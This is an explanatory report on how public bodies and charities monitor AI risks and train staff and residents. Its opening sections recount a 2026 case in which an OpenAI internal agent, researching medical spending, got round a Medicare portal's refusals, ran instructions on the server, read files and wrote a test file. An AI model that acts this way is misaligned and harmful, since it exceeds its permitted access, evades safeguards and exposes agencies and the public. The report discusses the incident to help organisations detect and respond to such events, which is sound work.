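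The first task is mostly to keep the AI inventory current. *AI in Local Government* (Heaton, 2026), a briefing for the National League of Cities, cites Menlo Security's figure that 68% of employees use free AI tools through personal accounts. Menlo sells protection against data leaks from such use, so an office would learn more from an anonymous survey of its own staff.

But an organisation is also affected by AI systems it didn't choose. Claimants consult chatbots before they fill in a form, fraudsters use AI to forge documents, and in 2026 AI agents began visiting government websites uninvited. One Australian agency learned of such a visit twelve weeks later.

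### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a public website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI hadn't intended the breach. It had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures. When the portal refused some requests, the agent found a way round the refusals.

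OpenAI later described the method in an email to the agency. The model had found that the server would run instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said the agent had opened both public and non-public files and that he didn't believe it had reached any personal information.

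| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff open the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
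| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed anything for nearly eight weeks, and OpenAI then took about four weeks to email the agency. The email waited only about a day and a half in the agency's inbox, though much of the criticism concerned that inbox. It was an address for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day and which attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

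OpenAI found the incident only because it began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that its response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models live during tests, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

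Later disclosures also undermined an official reassurance. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the agents' contacts with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites.

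### What the agency could have seen for itself

Albanese said investigators would ask why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The public still doesn't have the answer. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The following account of the agency's missed chances is therefore partly inference.

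Agencies could have acted on one warning without any knowledge of AI. Before the June access, the Department of Home Affairs had published an advisory on the most capable AI models. It told agencies that they didn't need access to such models to protect themselves and should fix long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. It also advised replacing or isolating old systems, as Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* notes. The Medicare portal was an old system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked for its data to move to the government's newer open-data site.

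The agent also left traces when it sent instructions where the portal expected a request for statistics, met repeated refusals and wrote a file that no employee had created. Server logs can record all of these, though the government hasn't said whether this server's did. Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock, but the national audit office, ANAO, had found its management of cyber incidents only "partly effective". The audit found that the agency had a system for monitoring alerts but that its recovery plans left out some systems, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident*.

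Once the Hugging Face attack became public in July, any organisation with a website had reason to ask whether an agent had visited its site too. A search of the portal's logs that month might have revealed the June visit before OpenAI found it.

The agency had no way to search OpenAI's data. The company was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of it, and has notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Affected sites include those of American universities, the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*. Australia's review recommended only that the government "consider" compulsory, time-limited reporting by developers, and legislation won't reach parliament until 2027. Until then, other affected organisations depend on a developer's goodwill to notify them and on having a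 contact address that somebody reads.

### Where to learn what AI can do

For the second task, a non-specialist has five main kinds of source, none of them written for a benefits office.

**Independent evaluators**, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, run their own tests on AI models. A manager can learn from their summaries whether AI can now do a certain kind of work, such as breaking into a weakly defended network, and whether that has changed since the last report. These evaluators mostly test for dangerous abilities, often with safeguards switched off, so their results are little help in predicting how often a chatbot will get a benefits deadline wrong.

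**System cards** are documents that developers publish with a new model, covering its test results, known weaknesses and safeguards. A manager can skip most of the technical detail and look for the company's own rating of the model and any uses it warns against. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, for example, the lesson for a small office was to install security updates faster.

The developer chooses what to disclose and when. On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, together with six reports. None of the reports appeared to mention the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on OpenAI's "Slow Track" for security reasons. That is defensible while a flaw is unfixed, but it means that the incidents most like an outside organisation's own problems may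 be published last.

**Incident databases** collect accounts of past harm. The AI Incident Database draws largely on news reports, and Bot Mutiny keeps a running tracker of OpenAI's agents. These are the easiest sources for a layperson to use, because they can read each entry and ask whether the same thing could happen in their own organisation. But the databases contain only disclosed incidents, so the Medicare access couldn't have appeared in one for 97 days. They also can't be used to work out the odds of an incident, because nobody records all the times a system worked properly.

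The **International AI Safety Report**, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 governments, reviews the research as a whole and is the best place to find out where experts agree and differ. The second edition came out in February 2026, four months before the Medicare access. Its editors had found a yearly schedule too slow, so they issued two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025.

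Members of **peer networks** can describe how a tool worked in an office like one's own. The National League of Cities' AI & Emerging Technology Forum brings together mayors, councillors and senior technology staff every quarter to evaluate tools and write guidance. According to Jordan, private companies advise the forum as "AI Partners" and will help write its handbook for public administrators. These companies know their products well but are unlikely to be the first to advise against using them. Nonprofits have similar groups, and 41% of the 340 respondents who answered this question in a survey by Wong and colleagues said they took part in one.

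| Source | What a non-specialist can take from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Whether AI can now do a type of task | Tests rarely resemble office work |
| System cards | A developer's own rating and warnings | The developer decides what to include |
| Incident databases | Concrete cases to compare with one's own systems | Only disclosed cases, often months late |
| International AI Safety Report | What experts agree and disagree on | Out of date on recent events |
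| Peer networks | Experience from similar organisations | Slow meetings, and sometimes commercial partners |

Staff can also learn by trying the tools. Heaton argues that it's hard to understand how AI fails without using it, and CivAI, the nonprofit he works for, gives free demonstrations of AI risks. At the James Irvine Foundation, employees used Microsoft's Copilot and later Anthropic's Claude, and found that this helped them understand the practical questions their grantees face. But public tools don't show everything AI can do. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one without a public product's safeguards, and trying ChatGPT would not have shown staff at Services Australia that an agent could do this.

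### How quickly a yearly briefing goes stale

Heaton's briefing of 27 March 2026 lists two emerging threats to local government. One is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in an email or web page hijack an AI assistant. The other is criminals using AI to run cyberattacks, as in a campaign where hackers had Claude do 80–90% of the work. Less than three months later, the OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal without a criminal directing it. If a city had briefed its staff from this list in March and planned the next session for March 2027, the staff would have spent most of the year unaware that an agent could do this by accident.

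The briefing's advice has stayed useful longer than its list of threats. Limiting what a system can reach, keeping backups and installing updates promptly all help against an intruder, whatever its motives. A yearly session on these habits is enough.

An organisation needs more frequent briefings to keep up with new AI abilities. If developments happen at random times, the average delay before the next briefing is half the interval between briefings, which is six months for yearly briefings and about two weeks for monthly ones. Any delay in the briefing's sources adds to this.

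Those months can matter, for example in fixing software flaws. In November, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that AI had helped cut the time between someone finding a flaw and an attacker using it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. An office that installs updates once a month leaves a new flaw open for 15 days on average, 36 times as long as those 10 hours.

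Burke gave no method for the figure. It implies that the window shrank more than 2,000-fold, so the old and new numbers probably count different things. The Home Affairs advisory described a much smaller change, with attack timelines shrinking from days to hours. Both accounts put the current figure in hours, so an office can plan for hours with some confidence and ignore the rate of change. The measure also depends on both how attackers behave and what AI can do, and it doesn't cover forged payslips or wrong answers from a chatbot.

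### Illustration: a benefits office's page of signals

The third task, making decisions, is easier if the office decides in advance how it will respond to each kind of news. This table is for the invented benefits office with a chatbot on its website, and the times are assumptions. One person reads each signal and should have a deputy.

| Signal | Source | Reader | Minutes a month | Decision it triggers |
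|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the chatbot's model or adds an AI feature | Supplier's notices | Service manager | 20 | Rerun the saved test questions, and switch the chatbot off if errors pass the agreed limit |
| Staff are using a tool that isn't in the inventory | Anonymous staff question, error reports | Service manager | 20 | Approve it, replace it or block it |
| An official warning covers software the office runs | National cyber security agency | IT officer | 25 | Update at once, or take the system offline |
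| The website receives odd requests or contains unexplained files | Log summary from the web host | IT officer | 25 | Preserve the logs and call in the incident team |
| Other offices receive convincing forged payslips | Peer network, fraud team | Fraud officer | 15 | Stop accepting a payslip as sole proof of income |
| A developer reports a new dangerous ability or a runaway agent | System cards, incident databases | Service manager | 15 | Ask the supplier in writing whether the office is affected, and search the logs |

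The reading takes two hours a month, or 24 hours a year, about as much staff time as sending three people to a one-day briefing. Acting on a signal takes extra time. If the office keeps 50 test questions and each takes three minutes to ask and check, rerunning them after a change of model adds two and a half hours to that month's work.

The page should include only signals that could change what the office does. A new record on a mathematics test probably wouldn't qualify. If a row has led to no decision in a year, the office can ask whether its source is poor or the danger is rare. The website row should stay even then, because a year without problems there is good news.

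Monthly reading is too slow for an attack that unfolds in hours, so the IT officer should receive urgent official warnings as they come out. Messages to the address for security reports should also trigger an alert on someone's phone, which would cost almost nothing. At Services Australia, a phone alert would have saved about a day. Checking the portal's logs each month could have saved more than a month, if they held traces of the attack.

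Senior managers also need to back the decisions in the last column. An IT officer who has to find a director before taking the website down may lose critical hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to make a named executive accountable for AI risks, and to have their leaders accept in advance that urgent repairs will sometimes briefly interrupt public services. New Zealand's NCSC's *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI* suggests installing updates automatically where this would cause little disruption. A small office can adopt these measures at one management meeting.

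### Scenario exercises

A page of signals covers changes that have already begun. In a scenario exercise, people imagine a possible future in some detail and work out what they would need to do in it.

The James Irvine Foundation, which wants low-income workers in California to advance economically, has organised a workshop on AI with the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with AI's economic effects. The foundation's Lul Tesfai told Wong and colleagues that the workshop brings its grantees together with policymakers and people who study or build the technology. They imagine possible outcomes and ask what solutions each would require. The mix of people matters because a researcher may know which jobs AI could soon do, while a grantee knows what happens to a family when the work disappears. Wong and colleagues give no results from the workshop, so its effect on the foundation's grants is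 unknown.

Few charities could convene such a group, but a small office can hold a narrower exercise in an hour, using the Medicare case as a script. The staff imagine that an email arrives at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, claiming that an AI agent has read files on the office's server. They say in turn who would see it, how they would check whether it was a hoax, who could shut the site down, and when they would tell claimants. They write down every question nobody could answer, with a name and a date beside each. Security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also urge organisations to test their response plans before an incident, according to Defence Connect's *AI is 'rapidly transforming' cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn*.

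### Does any of this improve decisions?

No study seems to have tested whether following AI news or rehearsing AI scenarios helps a city or charity make better decisions. The nearest evidence comes from other fields.

The Cochrane review *Audit and feedback* (Ivers and colleagues, 2012) collected 140 trials in which clinicians received reports on their own performance. The typical gain was small, with a median rise of 4.3 percentage points in the share of clinicians following the recommended practice. Feedback worked better when it came more than once, came from a supervisor or colleague, and included explicit targets and a plan of action. Reports on a clinician's own work aren't the same as news about AI, but the pattern suggests that the decision column of a signal table does more good than a longer reading list.

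The best evidence on exercises is about the discussion afterwards. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that people who reviewed an exercise or event together performed about 25% better than those who didn't. However, this large effect applies to tasks the teams could repeat, and a charity may face a serious AI incident only once.

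Imagining the future can also mislead. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to think through many possible futures for a country. The exercise made so many of the futures seem likely that some experts gave them probabilities adding up to well over 100%. An office should therefore use scenarios to find gaps in its plans and not treat a vivid one as a forecast.

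Services Australia's experience is a reason not to rely on monitoring alone. The agency learned about the agent from the company running it, even though it had security analysts on duty day and night, a relevant federal advisory and an earlier audit whose ten recommendations it had all accepted.

### Should small bodies leave this to their associations?

A charity with 20 staff can reasonably object that two hours a month is time taken from clients, and that it is wasteful for hundreds of charities to read the same system cards. An association can employ one person who understands the documents and send every member a page of conclusions. *A harder target*, a post on the blog geomastery, goes further and argues that Australia's central government should provide cyber defence directly to small bodies, because a legal duty to defend themselves would put the burden on those least able to bear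 it. It cites a government review which conceded that compliance reporting already takes scarce security staff away from security work.

The objection is right about most of the second task, because a small organisation gains little by reading system cards that a competent association has already read. It could replace the last row of the signal table with the association's bulletin. But many organisations have no such association. Most nonprofits in the NTEN and Bridgespan survey belonged to no peer group, and a forum that meets quarterly would discuss a new development six weeks after it happened, on average.

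An association also can't do the other two tasks. It doesn't know that a caseworker pastes letters into a chatbot at home, and it can't see the office's server logs or switch off the office's chatbot. When OpenAI warned the organisations its agents had reached, the company wrote to Services Australia directly. A charity that receives such an email needs someone who will open it, can judge whether it's genuine and knows whom to ring.

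## Does training staff change what they do?

Organisations usually report training as attendance. San José's count of about 1,000 trained employees, for example, doesn't show what they did differently afterwards.

Training can teach staff more, change how they act, or reduce errors and leaks in their work. In the benefits office, a caseworker might learn that chatbots invent deadlines, start checking deadlines against the rules, and so send fewer claimants a wrong date. But one result may not lead to the next. She may know this and be too busy to check, or she may check against an out-of-date leaflet.

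### What people know after a course

Short courses can raise quiz scores. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compares interactive and static lessons on AI. On fairness, average scores rose from 0.61 to 0.78 with the interactive version and from 0.61 to 0.65 with the static one. On some other topics, the two versions did about equally well.

Such gains may not reach far beyond the course. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes AI training for people from the Navy and community colleges. Trainees did significantly better on the quizzes after each unit, but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. The first group had only 13 trainees, so the tests could easily have missed a modest improvement.

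Other studies ask people to rate themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 American adults played the part of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, going through training. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group of 133. The survey in *AI Academy* (2025), on a programme for university instructors, includes a statement that the instructor knows how to tell AI-written assignments from students' own work. Agreeing with it shows only that the instructor is confident, and a confident instructor who is wrong could accuse an honest student of using AI.

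### Whether people catch wrong output

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the US, and many said they already check AI answers against other online sources. The researchers work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. The survey relies on people's own accounts and does not measure how many mistakes they find.

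The clearest evidence of changed behaviour comes from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 116 pupils aged 13 to 15. Some classes attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised judging answers and rewriting prompts. Two days later all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of these prompts left out important information.

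Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. Their final answers were also modestly better. The pupils' self-ratings beforehand didn't reliably predict any of these results, which is a good reason not to judge staff training by a satisfaction form.

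The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so they learned to notice incomplete answers, which is easier than noticing a wrong date in a complete answer.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 US government analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones. The analysts judged 40 images, received 30 minutes of expert training on typical flaws, such as malformed hands and impossible shadows, and then judged 40 more. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. An easier second set can't explain the gain, because half the analysts saw the two sets in the opposite order.

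Most of the improvement was on real images, which the analysts had too often called fake before the training. This matters because training can also make people more suspicious of real images. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training helped people spot fake faces but lowered their accuracy on real ones by 5 points. They tested their own analysts in the same session as the training, and the analysts knew that some images were fake, which they would not be told at work.

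The most relevant study on errors in AI-generated text is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

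Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained it, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. All the physicians had taken 20 hours of training, yet they still missed many errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the training was useless, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

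No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how many wrong AI answers trained and untrained office staff catch. The closest is a student trial that the vendor OwnYourAI summarises on its website. The trained students were no better than the control group at rejecting wrong suggestions, and they became more likely to ignore correct ones. A vendor's summary is weak evidence, but the result fits the worry that training makes people distrust AI answers in general.

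### The phishing trial

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Employers have trained staff to avoid them for about two decades, so the evidence on phishing training is much better than the evidence on AI training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system in California.

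The hospital system divided its staff at random into five groups of roughly 3,950 and sent them eight rounds of fake phishing emails in 2023. In four of the groups, people who clicked the link saw a training page with either plain advice or an interactive exercise. People in the fifth group who clicked saw only an ordinary error page.

The trained groups clicked on the fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. Trained and untrained staff clicked on the vacation message at about the same rate. Over the eight months, 56% of all staff clicked at least once.

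The pages probably did little because few people read them. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff finished only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a plain page showed no such difference.

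Every employee also had to take a yearly online security course. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The comparison was not randomised and can't rule out a lasting benefit that everyone had kept from earlier courses, but it doesn't support the idea that repeating the course every year reduces clicking.

### Would AI training do better?

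There are good reasons to expect the same disappointment from training staff to check AI summaries. People check a summary, as they inspect an email, while trying to finish another task. Most summaries are fine, so each check that finds nothing makes the next one feel less necessary. Knowledge also fades. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the gains from security training were gone after four or five months, and one in which they were gone after a month.

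In other respects, training staff to use AI safely is easier than training them to spot phishing. A phishing email comes from someone trying to deceive, who can switch to a better story when the first one fails. A chatbot that gets a date wrong isn't trying to deceive the caseworker, and she can check the date against the original notes. Some AI rules, such as the rule against pasting case notes into a free chatbot, don't require staff to detect anything. The hospital's control group had also already taken the yearly course, so the trial measured the effect of extra training. Staff with no AI training have more to learn in their first hour.

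Small gains from training are also worth more with AI errors than with phishing. An attacker who sends 1,000 phishing emails may need only one click, so cutting the clicks from 120 to 103 may not keep him out. But if an office sends 1,000 AI-drafted letters a month and training reduces the share with a serious mistake by 1.7 points, 17 more claimants a month get a letter without one. The 1.7 points is the size of the phishing effect, used here as an illustration because nobody has measured the effect for letters.

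### The AI literacy duty in EU law

Article 4 of the EU AI Act makes AI literacy a legal duty for providers, who develop AI systems or put their own name on them, and for deployers, who use AI systems under their authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that a deployer can be a company, a public authority, an agency or any other body. A city hall in Lyon or a two-person charity is therefore a deployer when its staff use a chatbot at work, but someone who uses one at home for private purposes is not.

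The duty extends to "other persons" who use AI on the organisation's behalf, which seems to include contractors and volunteers. The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. An American university that sends AI-written feedback to students living in Spain could be covered, but San José's translation tool for its own residents wouldn't be.

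In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the duty, Digital Watch reports. The final amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept it in a weaker form and took effect on 27 July 2026.

| | Before the Omnibus | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must do | Take measures to ensure, as best it can, a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
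| Level that each person must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | None that the organisation has to guarantee |
| Help from public bodies | Not part of Article 4 | The Commission must publish practical examples, and member states must support organisations' efforts |

A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the amended duty an "obligation of means", so compliance depends on the organisation's efforts and not on what its staff can do afterwards. The old text also required only best efforts, so the practical change is smaller than it sounds. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic, though AI Campus is a learning platform and benefits from the duty's survival.

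Both versions of Article 4 require organisations to consider what their staff already know, what they use AI for, and whom it affects, so showing everyone the same video would be hard to defend. But Article 4 doesn't set a number of hours or require a test, so an organisation could comply with a course that doesn't change what staff do.

### A programme for four jobs

The next table is illustrative, and its hours are assumed, because the studies above don't test courses for these jobs. The sessions are short because the French workshop took two hours and the image training took 30 minutes. The table includes refreshers because knowledge fades within months.

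| Job | First session | Refreshers | Hours in the first year | What the person practises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1 hour | 15 minutes every quarter | 2 | Sorting 20 sample prompts into those the data rules allow and those they forbid |
| Lecturer | 2 hours | 30 minutes before each of two terms | 3 | Writing the AI rule for one course, and trying its assignments on a chatbot |
| Caseworker | 2 hours | 20 minutes every month | 6 | Comparing AI summaries with the original notes, some with planted mistakes |
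| Manager | 2 hours | 1 hour twice a year | 4 | Deciding whether to approve, restrict or switch off a tool, based on its error reports |

A clerk needs to know which tool the office has approved, what she must never enter into it, and whom to tell when something goes wrong. She doesn't need a detailed understanding of language models.

The lecturer also has to handle suspected cheating. Her training session should let her try to tell AI-written essays from students' essays and then show her how often she was wrong, which would be more useful than a list of supposed signs of AI writing. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a written checklist of visual clues, with no examples or feedback, didn't significantly improve people's ability to spot fake images.

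The caseworker gets the most training time because her mistakes can cause someone to lose their income. In each monthly session she might check three summaries, one of which leaves out a court date or gives the client the wrong number of children. The other two should be correct, and false alarms should lower her score, so that she can't get full marks by rejecting everything.

A caseworker should also learn not to trust a summary just because it cites a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had first answered a question correctly then saw a wrong answer from an AI model. They kept their own answer 92% of the time when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI, but only 35% of the time when they thought at least one did. Supporting sources also made them more likely to accept correct advice, so telling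 people to ignore citations would be a mistake. A caseworker can check a case summary against the original notes.

The manager has to learn how long a proper check takes. If she expects caseworkers to handle twice as many cases because of the new tool, they won't have time to use most of their training.

The programme takes 152 staff hours in the first year for an office with ten clerks, 20 caseworkers and three managers. Giving each of them 20 hours of training, the amount the Pakistani physicians received, would take 660 staff hours.

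The office can also test whether its training works by training ten caseworkers now and the other ten three months later. Just before the second group's training, it could give all 20 the same summaries with six planted errors. If the untrained group catches 30 of its 60 errors and the trained group catches 45, the gain is 25 percentage points, but the true gain could be anywhere from about 8 to 42 points. The actual uncertainty is even greater, because one careless reader can affect six of a group's 60 results. A test this small would miss a modest gain, but it would show whether trained staff still overlook half the errors.

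### Changes that don't depend on memory

An organisation can also alter the tool or the procedure so that staff have less to remember.

| Change | What staff no longer have to remember | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One approved tool, with a contract that protects data | Which chatbots are safe | Staff return to their own chatbots if the approved one can't do the job |
| Software that blocks certain data | Not to paste in bank or identity numbers | It recognises a number more easily than a person described in a story |
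| A required second reader | To have someone check before a letter goes out | The second reader trusts the summary as much as the first did |
| A reliability rating beside each AI answer | When to be suspicious | The rating can be wrong |

Only the reliability rating has good trial evidence behind it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong in three of them. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour that three other AI models had given each piece of advice. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4.

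Real tools are probably wrong less than half the time, so there would be fewer mistakes for the ratings to flag. A small charity also can't build such a display and would have to ask its supplier for one.

Blocked fields and approved tools can enforce a rule even when a caseworker is tired or distracted. The rule applies only inside the approved software, however, and she can still open a free chatbot on her phone.

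Having a second person check a summary is less reliable than it looks. If two people each independently miss 30% of the mistakes, only 9% get past both. But people who read the same fluent summary tend to overlook the same things, so the figure could stay close to 30%. Experience gives only partial protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

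It would probably help if the second reader wrote down the important dates and amounts from the original notes before opening the summary. At the eviction charity, the first check already took 12 of the 20 minutes the tool saved, so a second check of the same length would make using the tool slower than writing the summary by hand. A second reader therefore makes sense for letters that could lead to someone losing their home or income, but not for routine ones.

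A small organisation should probably pay for the approved tool and its data settings first, then give staff a few hours of practice on what the settings can't cover. A yearly video that staff click through is the first thing to cut.

### Why train staff at all?

Tools and procedures still depend on people who understand them. Both groups in the trial of reliability ratings had AI training, so it doesn't show that ratings would help people without it. Evidence on warnings also suggests that prior knowledge matters. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of AI health advice lowered people's trust in it by a little under half a standard deviation, but didn't make them surer when to rely on it. Only participants who did better on a test of AI literacy became more confident in their decisions. More confident decisions aren't necessarily more accurate, and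 the researchers measured literacy rather than teaching it. Still, a short warning under a chatbot's answer is unlikely to replace a course.

Training also covers situations that nobody has designed a control for. Software can block an account number, but a caseworker has to notice when a note without names still identifies a family. She also has to notice when the chatbot starts giving an old deadline, and the office finds out only if she knows that such errors matter and where to report them. Just over half of the university staff in EDUCAUSE's survey knew of a policy or guidelines on using AI at work, so even an hour spent explaining the rules would tell many people something new.

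Training staff is also a matter of fairness. San José can dismiss employees who break its AI policy, and other employers are likely to write similar clauses. A clerk who pasted a claimant's letter into a free chatbot because nobody had told her where the text would go has a good defence.

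## What can be taught to residents, students and clients?

Cities, universities and charities teach the public about AI for three main purposes. Classes on using AI tools help people write a job application or understand an official letter. Classes on fraud and false content help them avoid sending money to a caller with a cloned voice or sharing a fake video. Classes on taking part in decisions prepare them to question organisations that use AI on them, such as a benefits office that uses a chatbot. Someone who has learned to write good prompts may be no better at recognising a scam, so an organisation has to choose which purpose matters most to the people it serves, most of whom, unlike staff, don't have to attend.

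### Using AI tools: San José's "AI for All"

On 5 November 2025, San José's mayor, Matt Mahan, announced free AI courses for every resident. The Bay Area Council, a business association, created the programme with the city, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its *Council Partners with San Jose Mayor Matt Mahan, Tech Companies*. The programme's online portal, the council's *AI for All*, directs residents to courses from the three companies.

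| Supplier | Course | Length | Account | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI Essentials | About 6 hours | Coursera, with a licence lent by the city | Yes, for 80% or more on every assessment |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Fundamentals | Videos, mostly under 30 minutes | None needed to watch | Not at launch |
| Anthropic | AI Fluency | 1–2 hours, or up to 10 with exercises | Skilljar | Yes, for completion |

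San José has 500 licences for Google's course and lends them out like library books. The city has nearly a million residents, so there is about one licence for every 2,000 people. If each borrower kept a licence for a month, 6,000 people a year could take the course.

Residents can also learn in person. In March 2026 the city and San José State University opened an AI centre in the main library, with free classes and drop-in hours (San José Public Library, *City of San José and San José State University Open “AI Center*, 2026) and laptops for people to use (Government Technology, *New Center Expands Public AI Education in San Jose, Calif*). The San Jose Blog's *San Jose Opens New AI Training Center at Downtown MLK Jr. Library* (2026) puts the centre's total budget at around $800,000 and mentions a grant from the software company Adobe. The first AI for All workshops there, on 8 April, covered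 job applications and everyday uses of AI for older people (Smart Cities Dive).

The Bay Area Council plans to judge the programme by the number of residents trained and certified, the participation of underserved groups, and satisfaction. Neither it nor the city seems to have published any of these figures. Only Google's assessments would indicate what people know, and without a test beforehand they can't distinguish what people learned in the programme from what they already knew.

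A state pilot in San Diego has a better chance of producing useful evidence. It started in July 2026 with 500 community college students and people claiming unemployment insurance, according to the California Labor & Workforce Development Agency's *California launches first-in-nation AI literacy micro-credential program*. The state could check whether these claimants found work faster than similar claimants who didn't take part, which matters more to them than a certificate.

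### Suppliers as teachers

The obvious objection to AI for All is that three companies are teaching the public about their own products. For example, the portal's summary of ChatGPT Fundamentals says that enterprise chats are encrypted and that OpenAI doesn't train its models on them by default. These assurances don't cover residents with free accounts.

Suppliers also have little reason to teach people how to avoid AI. At a community event in Oakland in autumn 2026, where students met with older residents, 81-year-old Assata Olugbala asked for help removing Google's Gemini from her devices. "I've never invited it into my space," she told the Los Angeles Times (*At the epicenter of AI*, 2026).

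There is a reasonable case for using the companies' courses anyway. They are free to residents, the companies know their products better than a librarian does, and using courses from three competitors gives residents some choice. Some courses are also less promotional than others. Anthropic developed its course with two professors, Joseph Feller and Rick Dakan, around a framework intended for any AI system. Its four parts are deciding what to delegate to AI, describing the task well, judging the output, and taking responsibility for the result. The framework's Creative Commons licence lets others reuse it under certain conditions.

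The city doesn't seem to have answered the objection directly. At the launch, Mahan said residents should be "prepared for the pitfalls" of AI, and a joint steering committee is supposed to keep the programme fair and accessible. But the companies have seats on that committee, and a course that is open to everyone can still be biased towards its sponsor.

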